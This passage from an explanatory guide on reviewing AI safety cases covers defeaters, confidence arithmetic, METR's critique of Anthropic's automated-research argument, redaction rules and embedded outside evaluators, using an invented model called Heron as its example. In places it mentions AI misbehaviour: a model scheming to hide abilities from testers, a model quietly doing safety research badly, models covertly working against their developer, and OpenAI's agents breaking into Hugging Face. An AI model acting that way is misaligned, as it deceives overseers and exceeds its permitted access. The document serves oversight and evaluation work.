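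### Testing each inference

In this step, the reviewer assumes all the supporting claims are true and tries to describe a situation in which the conclusion is still false.

The developer of Heron's successor makes five supporting claims, about its filters, the routes they cover, the identity of customers with looser safeguards, its response to attacks and the security of the weights. Suppose a criminal takes over the account of a genuine security firm. The customer is still who it claims to be, the filters are working as designed and nobody has stolen the weights, but the criminal can now use the model with looser safeguards. The developer may notice only after the criminal has caused harm. The case therefore needs a sixth claim, about the security of customers' accounts.

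Bloomfield and Rushby call a step deductive if the supporting claims guarantee the conclusion, and inductive if they only suggest it. They want every step to be as deductive as possible, because the writer then has to turn each hidden assumption into a claim that people can challenge, even though the underlying uncertainty remains. Deductive steps are often impossible early in development. They suggest that software for writing the safety case could then add a placeholder claim, in effect "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it, so that nobody forgets the gap.

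### Two kinds of defeater

A **rebutting defeater** is evidence that a claim is false. An **undercutting defeater** is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. These are invented examples for Heron's successor:

| Claim | Rebutting defeater | Undercutting defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block dangerous requests, even reworded ones | A tester rewords a request and gets a working exploit | The testers used only attacks that the filters had trained on |
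| The filters cover every route to the model | Contractors have been using the model without them | Staff checked only the company's own app |
| Customers with looser safeguards are who they claim to be | A criminal group has an account as a security firm | Staff checked only customers who had been with the company for years |
| The company will quickly notice and fix a successful attack | An attack circulates online for a month before staff react | The response team knew the date of the drill |
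| The weights are secure against the expected thieves | An intruder copies them | The security review took place before the company moved to a new data centre |

A developer facing a rebutting defeater has to fix the system or withdraw the claim, whereas better evidence may be enough to answer an undercutting defeater. Companies may be tempted to treat a rebuttal as a problem with the evidence, for instance by arguing that the tester who found the exploit was unusually skilled. That argument is fair only if the original claim excluded skilled attackers.

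Barrett and colleagues add a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a doubt about the quality of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby count these doubts as undercutting defeaters, and a reviewer would usually respond to both kinds in the same way.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a plausible, unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that one, up to the case's top-level claim. These claims may still be true, but the developer can't yet rely on them.

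One way to find undercutting defeaters is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure that compares the two probabilities:

weight = (P(evidence if the claim is true) − P(evidence if it is false)) ÷ (their sum)

Suppose testers attack the filters for 50 hours and fail. If the filters are strong, this outcome has a 95% chance. If they are weak, it might still have a 70% chance, because 50 hours isn't long. The weight of the evidence is the difference between the two chances divided by their sum, which is 0.25 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.15 on a scale that runs up to 1. If the testers had spent 1,000 hours, the chances might be 90% and 10%, and the weight would be 0.8. Both results could be summarized as "outside testers found no bypass", but the second would be much stronger evidence that the filters are strong.

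These percentages are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough labels such as low, medium and high. In their example, the evidence comes from a previous version of a system and may be useless if the requirements have since changed. AI developers face this problem often, because they may start testing before they have finished training.

### How confident one may be

Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims in the table. The conclusion needs all five, and for now the reviewer assumes that together they are enough to establish it. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the odds on the others, the reviewer can multiply:

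0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Five claims that each look solid give only 77% confidence in the conclusion.

The claims may not be independent. One team might run the filters, vet the customers and guard the weights, so a budget cut could weaken all three. The reviewer can still calculate a minimum confidence that all five claims are true by adding up their chances of being false, which are 5% each. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false at once, so there is a 25% chance that at least one is false, and the confidence is 75%. If the claims were always either all true or all false, it would be 95%.

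This "sum of doubts" method doesn't assume that the claims are independent, though Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one claim is false can never be more than the sum of their separate chances of being false, however the claims are related.

The 75% minimum depends on the five claims being enough to establish the conclusion, and the hijacked account shows they aren't. Suppose the developer adds the missing claim about accounts, and the reviewer is certain of it and 90% sure that nothing else is missing. If the reviewer treats "nothing else is missing" as one more claim, the confidence falls to 0.77 × 0.9, or about 70%, and the minimum falls to 65%.

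Larger cases do much worse:

| Necessary claims | Confidence if each is 95% likely and they are independent | Minimum if they are not | Confidence needed in each claim to reach 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0% | 99.9% |

A confidence of 77% means a 23% chance that some step in the argument is false. This is not the chance of catastrophe, because the model might do no harm even if a step is false, for example if nobody capable tries to misuse it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If 95% of the forecaster's predictions of sun come true, that figure describes how far to trust the forecaster.

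The arithmetic also penalises thorough work. A developer that splits a vague claim into ten precise ones makes its argument easier to check, but gets a lower figure than a developer that leaves the claim vague. A reviewer who compares two cases by their figures could therefore prefer the worse one.

A developer can gain confidence in a claim by offering two separate arguments for it. If each argument would be enough by itself and has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), provided they fail independently. The benefit is much smaller when the arguments rest on the same test or assumption.

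### Putting numbers on a cyber case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. In this method, the developer first builds the positive argument, then people search it for defeaters, and finally somebody assesses the remaining doubts and decides whether to accept them.

They concentrated on attacks of a kind nobody has seen before, for which the template relies on monitoring. They invented details to fill in this part of the case. In their version, the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, because:

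- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day;
- staff revise the safety case within five days of detecting it;
- the company takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

The total is seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the argument needs a side-claim that there are no delays between steps. Each of the three claims also needs a side-claim about its evidence, for instance that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. With these four side-claims, the argument has seven parts that could be wrong.

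Barrett and colleagues gave these parts illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90%. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum for overall confidence is zero. To reach 95% for this fragment, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of every part, and a full safety case has many more parts.

They also list two defeaters. New kinds of attack have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, and a company under commercial pressure might not follow its own shutdown procedure.

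Another part of their example has a weakness that they don't discuss. They use historical losses to argue that a new kind of attack won't cause more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, but they count those losses from the day somebody detected each attack. This leaves out any earlier damage, which could be most of the total if attacks can go unnoticed for weeks.

Some of the probabilities were very hard to estimate. For example, no data exist on whether an AI company's executives would take a profitable product offline within a day. The monitoring may also miss a new kind of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from that remaining doubt, which means estimating the harm from an unknown attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to argue that society could withstand such an attack, but they don't develop the argument.

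Engineers in other fields have also had trouble putting numbers on their confidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a review by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for doing this and got implausible results from all of them by making small changes to the methods' own examples. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such methods negatively and one positively.

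#### A panel of AI experts

To get more reproducible estimates, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel made up entirely of AI models. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that was small for its time, and gave them 40 different professional roles. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions that had since been resolved, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts they compared it with.

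They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters to the cyber case was. The panel gave a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, and a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage developers from shutting a model down. It put seven of the eight defeaters at 62% or higher. The exception was that a model might scheme to hide its abilities from testers who fine-tune it, which the panel put at 19%.

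The results varied by only four to seven percentage points between runs, but this consistency doesn't show that they are accurate, because fifty copies of one model share the same blind spots even when they are given different job titles. It's also unclear what some of the percentages refer to, since "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" specifies no date or measure. If the eight estimates are taken literally and the defeaters are assumed to be independent, the case has roughly a one in 3,700 chance of escaping all of them. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these problems as they improve the case, so the figure isn't a fair assessment of a finished case. But it suggests that such estimates are more useful for deciding what to investigate than whether to release a model.

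Reviewers should also ask how much of the other evidence came from AI, because a model that helps with safety research may do the work badly without disclosing it.

#### What Barrett and colleagues recommend

One proposal is for developers to first investigate defeaters that break the logic of the argument, then those that would force a major redesign. To rank the rest, a developer estimates how likely each defeater is to hold up and how much confidence would rise if it didn't, adds the two, and divides the sum by the effort needed to investigate. Undetected attacks scored (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38, ahead of executives ignoring the shutdown procedure, which scored (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85.

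The formula is flawed because a defeater's effect on confidence barely changes the score. If a defeater had no effect on the conclusion, the first score would fall only from 1.38 to 1.25. Barrett and colleagues let developers change the weights and advise them to test how much difference this makes. Multiplying the two figures instead of adding them would avoid the problem.

Their other proposals include using outside "safety-case red-teamers", writing common guidelines for assessing confidence, and showing executives the quality of the evidence and reasoning alongside any number. They also suggest stating the probability in the claim itself, which means the developer has to argue for that number directly. For example, the claim could be that the chance of cyber misuse costing more than a certain amount is below a certain percentage.

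On the main question, they agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the totals are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not as absolute measures of confidence. So a reviewer shouldn't report that Heron's safety case is "77% sound". It would be more useful to report which of the five claims is weakest and how much the conclusion depends on it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the most detailed public example of this kind of review. It covers five pages of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic didn't call those pages a safety case, but they contain a claim, an argument and evidence.

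#### What Anthropic argued

The threat is that AI could automate research and development in important fields, such as weapons, robotics or AI itself. Anthropic worries that very rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals could use new technology to escape human control. It concluded that there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

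The argument was that Opus 4.6 couldn't cause the harm because it couldn't do the research required. The model was not close to being able to fully automate AI research, which Anthropic used as an early proxy for other fields.

Anthropic's tests could no longer establish the first step. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold past which the test could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked the pace of progress across its models. The pace looked steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in that estimate. This left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence.

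The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed it met the threshold. They thought it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the background knowledge to set priorities.

#### The weaknesses METR found

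The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which METR rated as a significant problem. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. All 16 staff could have chosen it while believing that the model was nearly as likely as not to pass the threshold, so the answers couldn't show that the risk was very low.

METR also doubted that staff could judge this accurately. Having run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, it doubts that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their own work. Estimating how good a new model could become with better tools is harder still.

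METR considered several other weaknesses minor:

- Sixteen is a small sample.
- The survey's title and opening told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, the level at which Anthropic would need stronger protections.
- The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have encouraged staff to play down the model.
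- Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Following up may have been reasonable, because people do misread survey questions. But anyone who had misread the question in the other direction would not have been contacted, so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

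One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that one person didn't directly answer, and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR rated this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

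Only the original version of METR's review lists the miscount as an issue. METR dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR recommends reading the original, since it assesses the report Anthropic actually published.

METR also found two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic hadn't explained why AI research would be the first field in which AI became dangerous. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of how models and experts perform in different fields. Second, a model could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

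The survey gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. METR's doubts about calibration apply to these estimates too, so the estimates are weak evidence that research had sped up. But Anthropic can't easily dismiss them if it trusts the same staff's judgment that the model can't replace a researcher.

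#### Why METR agreed anyway

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. If METR had seen only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR had better evidence from elsewhere. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 on long software tasks, and by the time of the review, people had been using the model for months with no credible report that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR still considered the outside evidence necessary.

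Almost all of METR's objections were undercutting defeaters. METR explained why Anthropic's evidence didn't show that Opus 4.6 was unable to automate research, but had no evidence that it could. A reviewer can therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

Part of the evidence that persuaded METR came from months of public use, so Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model. A developer can't use the same evidence to justify releasing its next model, which may be much more capable. METR said its conclusion didn't extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had by then.

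METR recommended larger, neutrally worded surveys that either include an option such as "<1% chance" or let respondents give any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different inputs to research. Tracking these would help detect the partial automation that the survey missed.

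The problem had become harder by the next risk report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, and the company was noticeably less confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of that report but hadn't.

### Paper exercises and biased authors

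People can also object to safety cases in general because they can be what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", documents that exist to confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe.

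Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because engineers asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Barrett and colleagues accept that this is a real danger for AI developers. For example, a team trying to show that its model lacks an ability might unknowingly choose unusually hard tests.

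They propose an adversarial process, like prosecution and defence in court. The team that writes the case argues for safety as well as it can. Colleagues who didn't help write it then look for flaws, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

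Outside reviewers often arrive late, when changing the system is expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to look for defeaters from the start, and to record each one and what they did about it. If that record is empty, or lists only problems that were easy to fix, a reviewer can infer that the developers probably didn't look very hard.

Barrett and colleagues also reproduce a statement that a reviewer could sign, covering what they understand about the system, which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove the claim wrong. Signing it could also become a formality if reviewers copied their answers from one model to the next. The answer about evidence is the hardest to fake, because others can check later whether that evidence appeared.

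Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's argument for risk reports over company-written safety cases, wants companies to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases already serve this purpose in older industries, where developers gather evidence about risks throughout a project. In their view, Greenblatt is criticising the narrow version of safety cases that AI developers have adopted.

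That reply is only partly convincing, because a company that collects evidence throughout development still has a reason to present it favourably. Greenblatt's alternative has the same weakness. The section that METR reviewed was part of a risk report, and it still contained a leading survey question and a miscounted answer, both of which made the risk look lower. METR could find these faults because Anthropic had stated a specific claim, named the evidence for it and answered questions about the survey.

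### Cases that look only at deployment

As described in the previous section, Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe because the tests found no bad results. They accept that some researchers mention earlier stages, but think they do so in too little depth. They also object to a proposal for a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

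How much a model's training history matters depends on the claim. It adds fairly little if good tests show that the model can't find flaws in software. But if the claim is that the model won't deceive its users, the reviewer should also ask what the developer did during training to prevent deception, and how the developer knows that it worked.

The objection also applies after release. Feakins and colleagues mention a long-standing complaint about safety cases that are neglected once a system is in use. For Heron's successor, the reviewer could ask when someone last checked each of the five claims.

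### Writing the opposing case

In an influential 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, pointing out that authorities in older industries, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, considered risk cases and rejected them.

They also note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This weakens the objection, because the ministry's decision to keep its existing method is not strong evidence against adding a second document written by opponents. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the same engineering tradition, propose something very similar. In their "countercase", a separate team tries to show that the main claim is false. That team has an easier task than the developer, because it needs only one strong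 defeater.

A team that works entirely on its own may raise objections that have nothing to do with the developer's argument. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest starting from the original case and turning its claims into possible defeaters. For Heron's successor, the result might be a one-page scenario in which a criminal takes over a security firm's account, uses the account's looser safeguards to attack a water company, and goes unnoticed for a month. The developer would then have to show, with evidence, which part of that scenario couldn't happen.

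## Deciding who sees what, and when

A scenario in which a criminal hijacks a security firm's account would help both reviewers and criminals. Heron's developer has to decide who may read it and every other item in its disclosures. It can publish an item, give it to government in confidence, show it to outside reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, or keep it inside the company.

### Reasons for secrecy and what it costs

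Developers mostly give four reasons for withholding information:

- **Misuse.** A reader could use the information to cause harm, for example by repeating an attack on Heron's filters.
- **Security of the weights.** Details of how the company guards the weights would help a thief.
- **Trade secrets.** Competitors could copy an expensive training method.
- **National security.** A detailed description of a threat could reveal what a government knows about it.

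Secrecy also hides mistakes. METR could spot the problem with Anthropic's staff survey only because it knew the wording of the answers. When mistakes stay secret, other developers can't learn from problems they may share.

Items that are both commercially valuable and relevant to safety are the hardest to classify. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with past reviews as saying that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, if Anthropic had called the training exercises that led its models to guess passwords a trade secret, readers would not have learned why the models did it.

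### California's redaction rule

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents that the act requires it to publish, such as its framework and transparency reports. It may do so only where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

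Heron's developer might explain a redaction by writing, "We removed two paragraphs on how testers got past the biology filter, because attackers could repeat the method." Readers then know what is missing and which ground for redaction applies, which they couldn't learn from "Redacted for confidentiality." Embarrassment isn't a permitted ground, and a promise of secrecy to a business partner isn't enough by itself.

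The developer decides whether a redaction is necessary, and nobody has to approve it beforehand. Because the developer must keep the original for five years, an investigator who obtained it could later compare it with the published version. If Heron's report comes out on 15 March 2027 and the five years run from publication, the company must keep the original until March 2032.

The rule has a gap because it covers only information that the developer removes from a document. The transparency report requires summaries, and a company can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without redacting anything or having to describe the omission. The act's ban on materially misleading statements limits this, but readers can't tell that the detail existed.

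### Anthropic's test for a heavily redacted report

Anthropic gives itself more discretion in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It may redact risk reports to honour contracts, protect confidential business information or preserve someone's privacy, and it states that this list of reasons is incomplete. It promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and aims to justify each one briefly.

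But the policy has a test that SB 53 lacks. A report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, leaving readers of only the public version unable to meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

California's rule applies to each redaction separately, while Anthropic's test applies to their combined effect. The difference matters because a company could have a good reason for each of 30 redactions and still publish a report that nobody can evaluate.

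The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets the test. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and can object if they think the public one is inadequate. The policy requires outside review only if the report also covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. For a model below that threshold, Anthropic could publish a significantly redacted report without outside review unless the trust asked for one.

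When a review does take place, the reviewer gets a version with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. On redactions, the reviewer addresses:

- what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much;
- whether the stated reasons are convincing;
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
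- whether any of the missing material bears on the reviewer's own disagreements with the report.

The last point is the most useful to the public, because readers who can't see a passage can at least learn whether an expert who saw it thought it mattered.

METR (2026) used these criteria in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing the unredacted original. It also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on private evidence, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

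### Sorting Heron's information

Heron's developer could sort a sample of its information like this:

| Item | Who should see the full version | Reason | What the public can still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a biology test | Everyone | It helps readers judge the risk and gives an attacker almost nothing | The score, its range and the test setup |
| Question about a difficult step in making a dangerous virus | Government specialists | The question itself points to the step that matters, and the specialists can judge whether it is realistic | A harmless question of similar difficulty |
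| Summary of risk from internal use | Government, because the law requires it | It may describe unreleased products and gaps in monitoring | Most of the conclusions |
| Working attack on the filters | Outside reviewers and government testers | They need it to check that the fix also stops variations | Its severity, the effort it took and whether the company has fixed it |
| Training method | The company, plus reviewers if a safety claim depends on it | Competitors could copy it, but nobody can check the claim without it | The claim, and the reviewers' opinion of it |
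| Unfixed weakness in the system that stores the weights | The few staff who can fix it | Each extra person who knows about it makes theft more likely | After the fix, how long the weakness lasted and whether anyone exploited it |

The developer could reasonably change some of these decisions. If it suspected that a foreign state had already exploited the storage weakness, it should tell the government at once, because the government may be able to help and other companies may have the same problem.

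Many items also become less sensitive with time, so each decision to withhold something should include a date or event that triggers a review. Fixing Heron may not be enough to make the attack on the filters safe to publish, because the same attack might work on other companies' models. The developer should warn those companies before it publishes the method, if it ever does.

Giving information to government or reviewers doesn't fully replace publishing it. Officials may lack the time or expertise to use it, and a small group of reviewers will miss things that thousands of readers would catch. Developers that send material to a smaller audience should therefore also publish as much of it as they safely can.

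### Anthropic's resident reviewers

How much the public can rely on confidential review depends on what the reviewers can see and what they may publish. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access close to that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

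Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators, who may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share the architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The six evaluators can't share their work with METR colleagues, even those on other Anthropic projects.

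METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

This is the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. Because Anthropic could have blocked a review from the lowest tier, it helps to know an evaluator's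 tier before treating its published review as independent.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms.

Those negotiations were difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in the story The Indian Express carried, that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One of the two people said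 that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work, which might have deterred employees from speaking frankly.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

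The terms differ considerably. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
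| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and versions of the model from that run; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models that it uses only internally |
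| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' internal workings | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms in OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also allow the company to ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until the model is obsolete. Assessors should therefore publish the length of any delay and the reason for it.

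Some of the restrictions could hide important findings. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a month, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, for instance from the logs. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI suppress a true statement that Apollo lacks the access to prove. Apollo is still allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

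Transluce's restriction on internal models is more serious because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public will read only about models it can already use.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no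 standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

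### Judging a reviewer's independence

A reviewer that depends on a company's money or goodwill has a reason to be lenient. Under its policy, Anthropic must choose reviewers for its risk reports who have no financial interest in the company and whose success doesn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The trust must approve the choice. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and can screen Transluce's staff.

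Goodfire looks more like a contractor, as Mowshowitz also observes, because it will help OpenAI debug its training. That could well make the models safer, but Goodfire's reports will be weaker evidence about OpenAI than reports from someone with no part in the work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that no investigation is truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR's arrangement with Anthropic would also fail that standard, because Anthropic keeps some categories of information off limits. A more practical test is whether readers can find out what access the company refused. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

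Reviewers can make little use of access without enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside investigators spent only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one investigator described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A report should therefore state how many reviewers there were and how many days they had, as well as what they could see.

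### What release-based reporting misses

When Heron's developer releases it with a transparency report in March 2027, the company's staff may have been using it since the previous autumn. Before the release, it could have written much of the company's code and helped to train its successor, and someone could have stolen its weights.

Tests just before release come too late for dangers that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example, where the problem arose long before the final version that evaluators usually test. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. Testing the model by itself reveals little about these controls.

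Release dates also put pressure on testers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI employees worried they had too little time to complete tests properly. Companies at that time often published safety reports months after launch, or never. A legal duty to publish by launch day prevents late reports but makes hurried ones more likely, because every extra day of testing then delays the product.

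A company can avoid the duty by not releasing the model. The cost of writing a report is probably too small to deter a release by itself, given how much a leading model can earn. The larger problem is that companies hold models back over safety concerns, and the law then requires no transparency report on them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Waiting was reasonable, but while OpenAI waited, the release-based duty gave the public no right to know what had worried it.

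Lawmakers could instead require a report before a company's own staff start using a model. Companies can set a checkpoint at this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Requiring publication before internal use would be harder, because companies would have to rush to finish a report at two stages instead of one and reveal products long before they were ready to sell them. They could also argue about when "use" begins, since staff routinely try out models that are still in training.

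### The case for periodic reports

A report due on a fixed date doesn't delay any product release, so staff have less reason to rush it. It can also cover every model the company uses and the controls around them.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the advantage, because it disclosed an internal-only model, "Model 2", that a report triggered by release would never have mentioned. The model brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data.

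Outsiders can report periodically too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeatable. METR could disclose only the private information the companies approved, so readers did not see everything METR saw.

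The main drawback of periodic reporting is delay. Anthropic's risk reports can be up to six months apart, and the company has another 30 days to publish each one, so a model that staff began using just after one report's cut-off date could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic's separate 30-day deadline for riskier internal models helps, but the clock starts only when the company decides that a model meets the description, so a slow decision postpones the analysis.

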